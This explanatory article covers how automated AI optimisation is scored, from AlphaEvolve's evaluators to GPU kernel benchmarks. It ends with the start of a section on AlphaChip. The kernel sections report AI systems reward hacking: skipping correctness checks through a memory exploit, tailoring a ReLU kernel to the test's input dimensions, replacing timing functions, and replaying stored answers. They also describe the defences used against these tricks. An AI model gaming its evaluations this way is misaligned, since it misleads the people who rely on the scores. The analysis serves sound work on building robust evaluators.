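# Judging the results of automated AI improvement when people disagree about what counts as success

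## How does an automated improvement system know that it has improved anything?

Automated improvement is a way of making software, designs or AI systems better by repeated trial and selection. An AI system proposes changes, a program or procedure called the evaluator gives each changed version one or more scores, and the loop keeps the best versions and builds on them. Computer scientists have run such loops for decades, calling them genetic programming, but they had to write the rules for mutating programs by hand. Large language models now generate the mutations. In 2023, Google DeepMind used its system FunSearch to show that a language model could evolve a single function of ten or twenty lines. In May 2025 it presented AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite files of several hundred lines.

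An automated improvement system can tell whether a change is an improvement only by its score. Thousands of attempts can add up to a better program if the score tracks what people want, but otherwise they add up to a program that is just good at scoring. AlphaEvolve is a useful example because Google has published both its design and detailed instructions for writing evaluators.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

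A user supplies a complete, working program and marks the blocks of code that the system may alter. The program can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. The user also supplies the evaluator, which *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function *h* that takes a solution and returns a set of numbers, with higher numbers being better by convention. In mathematics, *h* can be very short. For example, if the user wants the largest possible graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property, *h* runs the candidate program, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size.

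In each cycle, the system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt with any background the user has provided. A language model then generates an edit, which specifies a passage of the existing code and its replacement. The system applies the edit, runs *h* on the resulting child program, and stores the child with its scores. The database keeps a variety of programs, not only the highest-scoring one, because a search that always works on the highest-scoring program soon stops exploring.

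AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation on which most of modern AI rests. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers by the schoolbook method and 49 by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and returned the lowest number of multiplications it found, plus the share of starts that reached this number. A program that reached 49 regularly therefore ranked above one that reached it by luck. The evaluator also rounded every entry of the method to an integer or half-integer, so that a method that was only approximately correct could not pass. After 15 mutations of the initial program, AlphaEvolve had a program that found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

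Novikov and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from the language model. They gave the model the same initial program every time, so that no attempt could build on an earlier one. This version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres, so the feedback from *h* contributed to the results.

Running *h* can take seconds or much longer. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. To avoid long tests of weak candidates, the user can arrange the tests in a cascade, from quick and easy to slow and hard, where a candidate moves on only if it has done well enough at every earlier stage. Fully testing 1,000 candidates at ten hours each would take 10,000 hours, but if a one-minute test first removes 95% of them, the total falls to about 517 hours. However,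 a cascade can discard a candidate that does poorly on the early tests but would have excelled on the later ones.

In the white paper's diagram of the system, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The human's part is harder than it looks in the diagram. For the mathematical problems, two mathematicians, Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the questions and advised on how to put them into a form that the system could score.

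### Google's own results

Google first used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. All the figures that follow come from the company, and some have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

The best-supported result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula, a few lines long, for choosing which machine should get the next job. Its evaluator was a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Engineers then gave the formula a held-out test by running it on recent workloads that had played no part in the search. Finally, they installed it across the whole fleet, and the measurements there agreed with the simulator. The formula recovers an average of 0.7%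 of Google's computing capacity.

The second case is a kernel, a small program that carries out heavy arithmetic on an accelerator chip. This one multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve evolved only the rule for cutting large matrices into tiles and left the arithmetic unchanged, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. Google collected the matrix shapes that occur in real use, gave half of them to the search and held out the rest. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time. A reader who sees only the first figure will overestimate the improvement. The estimates of labour saved are less precise. The white paper says the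 system replaced "several months" of engineering effort, while the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks.

FlashAttention is a widely used way of computing the attention step in language models. AlphaEvolve edited FlashAttention code that a compiler had already optimised, and Google DeepMind reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for one configuration of one model. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs, which random testing alone cannot establish.

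The last case is an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, and the chip's designers validated the change. Google did not report a percentage improvement for it.

A year later Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results of the same kind. In Spanner, Google's database system, the data physically written for each request fell by 20%, and new compiler strategies cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. The update also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design, but it contains much less than the white paper about how Google checked the numbers.

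### Getting a number without a person

Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) tells customers to define the problem, establish a scoring function, run the search, and deploy the result. Customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines, while Google's service proposes programs and receives the scores.

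The second step determines who can use the product. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the product's documentation, rules out using AlphaEvolve when a person has to judge each solution. A search may go through thousands of candidates, and the same candidate must get the same score each time. For matters of taste, Google Cloud suggests fitting a formula to an expert's choices between pairs, after which the formula does the scoring. The documentation lists four ways of producing the score.

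| Method | What it suits | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | A quantity that follows from the candidate's output by a formula | Counting the multiplications in a matrix method |
| Performance or load test | The speed, throughput or memory use of the code itself | Timing a kernel on the chip that will run it |
| Simulation or surrogate | Something too expensive or too noisy to measure directly | Replaying old workloads to test a scheduling rule |
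| Out-of-sample validation | The quality of a model or data pipeline that the candidate produces | Scoring a sales forecast on weeks that did not go into fitting it |

Many deployments combine two of these, using one that needs few resources to guide the search and a more demanding one to confirm the best candidates. Borg's formula was tested in that order.

Direct calculation can work even when nobody can run the result. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* that teams of Gemini agents had improved algorithms for quantum computers. Today's quantum processors are too small to run these algorithms, and ordinary computers cannot simulate them. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), Google therefore required a mathematical proof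 of every result in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and an idea had to pass Lean before it could enter the agents' shared notebook. For a circuit used in the study of nuclear fusion, a measure combining qubits (the units of quantum information) and operations fell by a factor of 11.8, and the memory requirement fell from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338. A proof can establish whether a circuit meets its specification, but not how to weigh qubits against operations. Infobae also found no mention of an independent evaluation in the company's post.

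### When the score and the aim come apart

In most cases the evaluator scores a proxy, a quantity that is cheap to measure and stands in for the outcome people care about. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* has a small example from game-playing programs. The aim is to win matches. Wins are a coarse signal, though, because many candidates will win the same number, and the search then cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless program. The advice is to add points as a tie-breaker:

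score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* below 1.

Because the fraction never exceeds 1, points can't outweigh an extra win when *w* is below 1. With *w* = 0.5, a program with three wins and 60% of the points scores 3.3, and a program with four wins and 10% of the points scores 4.05. If *w* is 5, the order flips, to 6.0 against 4.5. The search will then favor programs that collect points but lose matches. This happens without any bug in the code, and the score will rise from generation to generation just as it would in a successful run.

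This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. In cruder cases the candidate finds an input on which the evaluator miscalculates, or obtains the test data. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends, among other defences, validating the winners on held-out data after the search. This catches a candidate fitted to particular test cases, but it doesn't help with a badly chosen *w*, because the score on the held-out matches would reward points in the same proportion.

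Google Cloud's advice on the most basic safeguard, checking correctness, is not quite consistent. One page recommends a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it is. *Evaluator implementation patterns*, another Google Cloud page, recommends partial credit, with a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because knowing that a program is nearly right guides the search better than knowing only that it is wrong. Each recommendation makes sense separately, but partial credit can rank a faulty program above a correct one. If the score adds the share of tests passed to the speed-up, a program that passes four tests in five and runs twice as fast gets 2.8, while a fully correct program that runs one and a half times as fast gets 2.5. Partial credit is safe during the search only if the final program must pass a strict gate, or if the penalty for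 a failed test is larger than any possible gain from speed.

### Software without a number

InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, a news article of July 2026, quoted a programmer who had asked in May how this kind of optimisation carries over to ordinary code. The programmer wrote that most production software is not chip design or kernel optimisation but "business logic with unclear success criteria." Business logic is the set of rules by which a firm's software handles its orders, prices, refunds and permissions. A shop's program for approving refunds may run in a millisecond and pass every test, even though nobody at the shop has written down what would count as approving refunds better.

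InfoQ largely accepted the point. Every customer on Google's list had a number to optimise, such as forecast error, walking distance in a warehouse or chip area, and the figures all came from Google or the customers themselves, with no independent benchmark. The list includes only problems that passed the entry test, so it can't show how many fail. Google does not claim otherwise. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out using the system to tidy code or make it follow good engineering practice, and reserves it for cases where all the candidates work but only some perform well enough.

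The programmer's remark came from berlianta's thread *AlphaEvolve* (2026) on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers. Other participants were more hopeful. One argued that models are getting better at handling ambiguity, that coding agents already ask when an instruction is unclear, and that they will soon look up the answer in recorded meetings. That may well work where somebody has the answer. Another participant wondered whether the boss's, the client's, the analyst's or the developer's word would count for most. Choosing between people who disagree is a different problem from finding an answer that somebody already has, and the phrase "unclear success criteria" covers both.

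A crisp criterion is a standard of success that people have agreed on in advance and that a program can compute, such as the number of multiplications in a matrix method. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The first property on his list is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". Agreement rightly comes first, because a program can also compute standards that nobody shares.

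A criterion is unclear when nobody has stated it precisely enough to apply. Novikov and colleagues give an example from their own work, the simplicity of an evolved program. "Simple" could mean that the program has few lines, that it has few branches, or that a new colleague can understand it in ten minutes. AlphaEvolve lets a language model grade such qualities and add the grade to the other scores. The search can then proceed, but the grade is only as meaningful as the model's unstated standard for simplicity.

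A contested criterion is one on which the people concerned disagree, even when each version is perfectly precise. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* happens to contain a good example, although it appears there as a matter of technique. A retailer wants goods to be in stock and also wants to hold little inventory, so the score is

*w*₁ × in-stock rate − *w*₂ × inventory level.

Suppose, using invented figures, that policy A keeps 99% of goods in stock with 1.3 times today's inventory, and policy B keeps 95% in stock with today's inventory. Each policy's score is the fraction of goods in stock times one weight, minus the inventory level times another. With weights of 10 and 1, A wins by 8.6 to 8.5. With weights of 5 and 1, B wins by 3.75 to 3.65. A sales manager may favour the first pair of weights and a finance manager the second. Both can compute a precise score, and AlphaEvolve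 could search using either. The problem therefore passes the entry test, which requires only that a numerical score exist.

### Four things to disagree about

When two people disagree about whether a system has improved something, they may disagree about the measurement, the baseline, the proxy or the goal. It helps to know which, because evidence that would settle one of these disputes is often useless for another.

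People can disagree about whether a measurement is accurate. Timings on real hardware fluctuate, so Google Cloud advises doing warm-up runs and taking the best of several timings. A simulator can also fail to match the system it simulates. More measurement settles these disputes, as it did when Google checked the Borg simulator against its fleet.

An improvement is measured against a baseline, the existing solution, and if the baseline is weak, even a faultless measurement can make the result look better than it is. AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit improved on the engineers' source code, but Novikov and colleagues mention that later design tools independently caught the same simplification. It is therefore hard to see that the change gained anything over the chip that would have been manufactured anyway, except that the simplification came earlier. AlphaEvolve's claim to have beaten a 56-year-old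 record for matrix multiplication also depends on the baseline. A footnote in the white paper grants that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, as Strassen's can. The claim holds within the class of methods that can be applied this way.

People who accept the measurement and the baseline may still doubt the proxy. Counting multiplications leaves out additions and data movement, which also take time on a chip, so a method with 48 multiplications may not run faster than one with 49. Doubters will want to see whether the proxy and the real outcome improve together, here by implementing the method in a program and timing it.

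The remaining disagreement is about the goal. The sales manager and the finance manager may agree on the stock figures, on last year's policy as the baseline and on in-stock rate as a fair stand-in for satisfied customers, but they will still choose different policies. Google Cloud's documentation offers a partial solution. They can set a ceiling on inventory, let the system find the best in-stock rate beneath it, and repeat the search with several ceilings. This produces a list of the best trade-offs the search could find. The list may be useful because it shows how much more stock each extra percentage point of availability requires, but someone at the retailer still has to choose from it.

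## Can a measured speed-up of a GPU kernel be trusted?

GPU kernels are a good test of how far one can rely on an apparently clear score, because running time looks like the easiest criterion to agree on. The people at a retailer may want different things from a stock policy, but nobody wants a slower kernel, and anyone can time two kernels to see which finishes first.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does thousands of small calculations at once, and a GPU kernel is a program that runs on it. Most AI developers never write kernels themselves. They use PyTorch, a Python library. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch launches a ready-made kernel for each operation in turn. If a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant and sets the negative numbers to zero, PyTorch launches three kernels, each of which reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its output back. A programmer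 who knows CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, can fuse these operations into one kernel so that the intermediate numbers never leave the chip. The fused kernel does the same arithmetic but moves much less data to and from main memory.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, which Stanford researchers published in February 2025, is the usual test of whether language models can write fast GPU kernels. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3). Each task is a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a kernel that computes the same thing faster.

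The evaluator first checks correctness by giving the same random inputs to the PyTorch code and the new kernel and comparing the outputs, allowing for small differences from rounding. If the outputs match, it times the kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took the mean of ten timed runs, after three runs to warm up the chip. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time, so 2 means twice as fast.

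One common way to summarise speed-ups over many tasks is fastₚ, a measure introduced by KernelBench. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch in eager mode. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and writes nine correct kernels, of which six are faster than PyTorch and two are more than twice as fast. Then fast₁ is 0.6 and fast₂ is 0.2.

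The other summary is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* speed-ups. It suits ratios because a speed-up of 2 and a slowdown to 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25. It is also less affected by outliers. If 99 kernels match PyTorch and one has a measured speed-up of 374, the ordinary average is 4.73 and the geometric mean is 1.06. However, researchers usually compute the geometric mean only over the tasks that a model solved, so a model can raise it by failing tasks on which its kernels would have been slow.

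### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated system for improving GPU kernels. The system translated PyTorch code into a working kernel, prompted several language models for faster variants, and tested them. Before each new batch of variants, it gave the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that some of the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

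The technical report *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) says that the system at least matched PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The project's web page listed much larger speed-ups for single operations, up to 381 times for one kind of normalisation and 147 times for multiplying triangular matrices.

Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one user found a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the error to a subtle bug in the code. By 24 February the company had issued a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), admitting that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had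 avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". In the amended technical report, Sakana thanks a Twitter user, main_horse, for the discovery and refers to "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage matters because a search keeps whatever scores highest, and a kernel that skips its work will usually score higher than one that does it.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the benchmark, describes a similar cheat. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator then reads its "output" from memory that still holds PyTorch's correct answer. The measured time is accurate, but it isn't the time needed to do the computation.

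Sakana rebuilt its evaluator and published the result in September. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels that exploited these loopholes had recorded speed-ups of between 50 and 120 times. Their new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting states, and covers the backward pass, which a network needs only in training. On this benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass and gained less in the backward pass. Sakana's announcement page now carries the paper's abstract in place of the original claim.

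The two sets of results come from different versions of the system, so readers can't simply subtract one from the other. Still, readers who looked at the February median of 1.34 would have been much less misled than those who looked at the maximum, because a handful of false results can produce any maximum but hardly move a median.

### A limit that no kernel can beat

The Stanford lab recommends comparing the measured time with the shortest time the task could take on the chip, which requires no second measurement. This minimum exists because a chip can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second.

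The lab's example is the product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip, with numbers in the 16-bit format BF16. Each entry of the result requires 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations (137 GFLOP), for the whole matrix. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion such operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). The arithmetic therefore takes at least

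137 GFLOP ÷ 990 TFLOP/s ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

The chip must also read two matrices and write one. At two bytes per number, that is about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds to transfer at 3.35 terabytes a second. Arithmetic and memory transfer can overlap, so the limit is the longer of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, something is wrong. The lab advises suspicion even of times just above the limit, because real kernels never use a chip perfectly.

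The same check would have exposed the most extreme result in *KernelBench-Verified*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that scored a speed-up of 374 on ReLU, the operation that replaces every negative number with zero. The input has 4096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so reading it and writing the result means moving about 12.9 gigabytes. The H200 chip used in this test moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so the task takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel within that limit could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took about a second. The Stanford lab reports about 7 milliseconds for its ReLU task on the slower H100.

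A fraudulent kernel can still pass this check if its claimed gain is modest. A time below the limit doesn't prove cheating either, because the figure of 137 GFLOP assumes the schoolbook method, and other methods, such as Strassen's, multiply large matrices with fewer multiplications. Lin and colleagues therefore treat such a time as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation of the limit.

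The revision also fixed tasks that could give a meaningless score even to a kernel that did not cheat. Dozens of them had finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel made up most of the measurement. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the inputs until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Other tasks had answers that barely depended on the input. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had dropped 43 tasks for this and similar faults. One computed the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1, so the mean is the same for every input. The lab fixed such tasks where it could and replaced the rest.

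Zhang and colleagues found that three Level 2 tasks were still faulty because their chain of operations always produces zero. A kernel that returns zeros without computing anything can score between 30 and 200 on these tasks, and no test input will expose it because zero is the right answer. The researchers removed all three tasks from the scoring.

### A faster baseline and harder tests

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford gave seven models the KernelBench tasks to find out how much of the reported progress would remain under stricter scoring. Each model made five attempts per task, without feedback between them, and was scored on its fastest correct kernel. The researchers then changed the scoring in two ways.

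Zhang and colleagues' first change made PyTorch faster by switching on a mode called TF32. On Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 and its successors, this mode lets PyTorch send ordinary 32-bit multiplications through Tensor Cores, the special circuits for matrix multiplication in Nvidia's data-centre chips. TF32 rounds the numbers more coarsely and can speed up large multiplications by a factor of up to eight. A developer can switch it on with one line of code. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with the mode off, so a model could achieve an impressive speed-up by calling Nvidia's own library with the mode on.

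The second change was a set of hidden tests. KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested each kernel with those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They gave no credit to a kernel that failed on any of the four distributions.

The negative inputs exposed the shortcut in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the standard inputs contain no negative ones, so the kernel could pass the standard test by returning its input. It did this only when the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, and it computed ReLU properly for any other size. Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate. Whether or not that is the right word, the code was plainly tailored to the test, and a test that varied only the input's size would have missed the shortcut.

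Other kernels failed without any trick. One computed a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, a textbook shortcut that loses accuracy when the two quantities are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large. A failed hidden test is therefore evidence that a kernel is wrong, but not always evidence of reward hacking.

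Under both changes, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Its kernels had seemed 43% faster than PyTorch on average but were slower. No model's mean reached 1 at any of the three levels.

| Model | Geometric mean speed-up | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Tasks using less memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
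| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but their average speed-up was 0.88, which is a slowdown, because the losses were larger than the wins. The 53% is the relevant figure for a developer who can test each kernel and keep only the faster ones, while the average matters to someone who has to install all of them.

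Switching on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's mean speed-up more than the hidden tests did, especially on the Level 2 chains, where matrix multiplication takes up much of the time. There, TF32 cut the mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests cut it only slightly further, to 0.85. On the single operations of Level 1, the hidden tests alone cut the mean from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90. TF32 doesn't speed up operations like ReLU, which involve no matrix multiplication, and such simple operations are also the easiest to fake.

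Zhang and colleagues also counted how many tasks each change affected. A task counted as affected by the baseline if the baseline at least halved the speed-up of one or more of the seven models, and as affected by the hidden tests if they failed a kernel that had passed the standard test. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. Neither affected the remaining 64.8%, so these results don't show that most KernelBench scores are fake.

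A further experiment supports the view that the old baseline had inflated the results. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default when numbers are in BF16, so a kernel gets no easy gain from using them. With BF16 numbers and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1.63 on Level 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that multiplication takes half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so memory traffic takes up a larger share of the time and fusing operations saves more. That sounds right in general, but it doesn't fit their main example very well, a five-step task on which GPT-5.5 scored 1.70 in BF16 and 0.21 in TF32. By their own estimate, the PyTorch version takes about 0.95 milliseconds in TF32, of which fusion could save 0.15. Failing to save 0.15 milliseconds cannot make a program almost five times slower, so something else must have gone wrong in the TF32 kernel. The BF16 prompt also told the models which precision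 to optimise for. The gain in speed came with a lower success rate, as GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16, against 99% before.

These results come from the best of five first drafts. AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer instead run long searches with feedback, which Zhang and colleagues expect would improve both correctness and speed. Their result therefore does not contradict Google's 23% gain on the kernel for training Gemini. They also expect feedback to bring new risks. A model that learns which hidden test it failed can change its code to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault.

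### Protecting the clock during a long search

*SOL-ExecBench*, which Nvidia published in March 2026, shows how often agents cheat when they get feedback. Lin and colleagues set several agents to work on each of its 235 tasks, which were taken from 124 AI models. The agents could submit code to the evaluator, and after each round the next agents could see all the valid solutions so far and build on them. One undetected cheat can therefore become the starting point for all later work.

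The evaluator rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. These were the most common reasons:

| What the submission did | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task called for | 259 | Stricter limits on numerical error |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that those functions have not changed |
| Did its work where the timer did not register it | 100 | A ban on parallel work queues |
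| Stored the right answer during the correctness check and replayed it during timing | 67 | New copies of the inputs at new memory addresses for every run |

Lin and colleagues also fixed the chip's clock frequency, emptied its cache before every timed run, and ran each submission in its own process. An LLM judge, a language model that grades results, read all the code before the code was run. A person reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline, since a false record would spoil every later comparison.

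The 14.5% counts only what these defences caught, so it leaves out any cheat that got through, and it may include some legitimate kernels that the LLM judge misread. To look for cheats that got through, Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both of their changes. Both models flagged six of these kernels, and human reviewers found that four were real hacks. That count excludes kernels that only one model flagged. The Stanford lab reports that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear whenever it closes the known ones, and it strongly recommends inspecting any kernel with a high score.

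Lin and colleagues also object to speed-up as a measure, because it depends on how slow the baseline was. They prefer to ask how close a kernel has come to the physical limit. If *T*ₖ is the kernel's time, *T*_b the baseline's time and *T*_SOL the limit (SOL stands for "speed of light"), the score is

*S* = (*T*_b − *T*_SOL) / [(*T*ₖ − *T*_SOL) + (*T*_b − *T*_SOL)].

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. On two different tasks, the baseline might take 100 microseconds and the new kernel 60, a speed-up of 1.67 in both cases. If the limit is 50 microseconds, the kernel scores 0.83 and there is little room for improvement. If the limit is 5 microseconds, it scores 0.63, and a much better kernel may be possible. In Nvidia's own results, a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

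The score still depends on the baseline, however, because *T*_b is in the formula. Nvidia keeps the baseline programs private and may replace them as better ones are found. When it does, the same kernel will get a lower score.

### From one kernel to a running service

Even a real, accurately timed kernel speed-up is only a proxy for what people who run AI models want, which is faster answers. A kernel is one small part of the software that produces those answers, so Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, tested kernels inside that software. They took 31 changes that the maintainers of PyTorch and of two systems for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, had already accepted. An AI agent received a description of each change and had to write the kernel in Triton, a Python-like language. The researchers then put the agent's kernel into the original software and ran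 three kinds of test: unit tests of the kernel, a test of whether the AI model still answered as accurately, and a measurement of how long users would wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) and for each one after it.

Averaged over five models, 43.23% of the attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 18.71% succeeded overall. To succeed, a kernel had to pass the unit tests, preserve the model's accuracy and keep the waiting times for the first token and for later tokens within about 2% of the original's. More than half of the kernels that passed every unit test therefore failed in a working system. Among the kernels that passed the unit tests, the average speed-up was 1.06 for the first token and 0.96 for later ones. The first figure is raised by GPT-5.4's 1.375, which Huang and colleagues discount because so few of its kernels passed.

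A speed-up of about 1 means something different here than in KernelBench, because the baseline here is the kernel that expert reviewers accepted into the software. An agent that scores 1 has matched the experts. With only 31 tasks, a single success changes a model's success rate by three percentage points, so the ranking of the five models is not very reliable. The gap between the share of kernels that pass unit tests and the share that work in practice is much larger than three points.

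### Disagreements that a better clock cannot settle

Suppose that the kernel does its work and the timing is accurate. People can still disagree about whether it is an improvement.

People can disagree about the baseline. PyTorch can run code in eager mode or through its compiler, torch.compile, which fuses operations automatically. In Sakana's February report, the median speed-up on complete networks was 1.29 against eager mode and 0.92 against the compiler. The exploit makes the exact values doubtful, but both comparisons used the same kernels. Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode as their baseline because the compiler fails on some programs, and they acknowledge that a compiled baseline would have made the models look worse on the longer tasks. The right baseline for a particular user is whatever that user would otherwise run.

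Reduced precision is harder to judge. The most common violation in *SOL-ExecBench* was calculating with less precision than the task required, yet *KernelBench-Verified* treats PyTorch with TF32, which also reduces precision, as the realistic baseline. The two positions are compatible, since Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the results stay within tight limits. But someone has to set those limits, and a limit that suits a chatbot may not suit a weather model. Limiting the error of each kernel may not be enough either. In *RealisticTritonBench*, fewer than half of the kernels that passed their unit tests preserved the AI model's accuracy.

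Researchers also disagree about how general a kernel has to be. In their September paper, Lange and colleagues object that KernelBench is unsuitable for finding general-purpose kernels because it tests each kernel on only one input configuration. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the sizes fixed, because programmers often write kernels for one size and regard this as legitimate optimisation. A company that runs one model with fixed dimensions can use such a kernel, but the maintainers of a public library probably can't.

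A speed-up doesn't measure memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. The model saved memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete networks. Speed and memory use sometimes improve together, as in a GELU kernel that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch with about half the memory. But a kernel that is twice as fast and needs three times the memory may not run at all on a GPU whose memory is already nearly full.

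None of these benchmarks scores how easy a kernel is to maintain. In *RealisticTritonBench*, 20 of the 31 tasks are changes to existing kernels, and seven of those changes fix faults or add functions. The sample is small, and Huang and colleagues chose the changes partly because they came with tests, but it shows that engineers go back to kernels after writing them. Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained compiled machine code disguised as text. Such a kernel could be fast and correct, but an engineer who had to adapt it to a new number format would have no source code to work from.

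## Does AI lay out chips better than people do?

A search for faster GPU kernels can time each one in milliseconds, but measuring the speed of a chip layout can take hours because it depends on several later design steps. A system that tries thousands of layouts therefore needs a quicker score. AlphaChip, a layout system that Google researchers introduced in 2020, minimises such a score, and Google says AlphaChip's layouts beat those of the company's own engineers. Researchers who ran AlphaChip on public chip designs found that human experts and a commercial program usually did better. The two sides have argued since 2021, partly about whether the tests were fair and partly about whether the quick score reflects what chip designers want.

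### What AlphaChip minimises

A large chip design has up to several hundred big blocks called macros, such as memories, and thousands to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they do not overlap and leave enough room for the cells and wires. Software then places the cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routes the wires.

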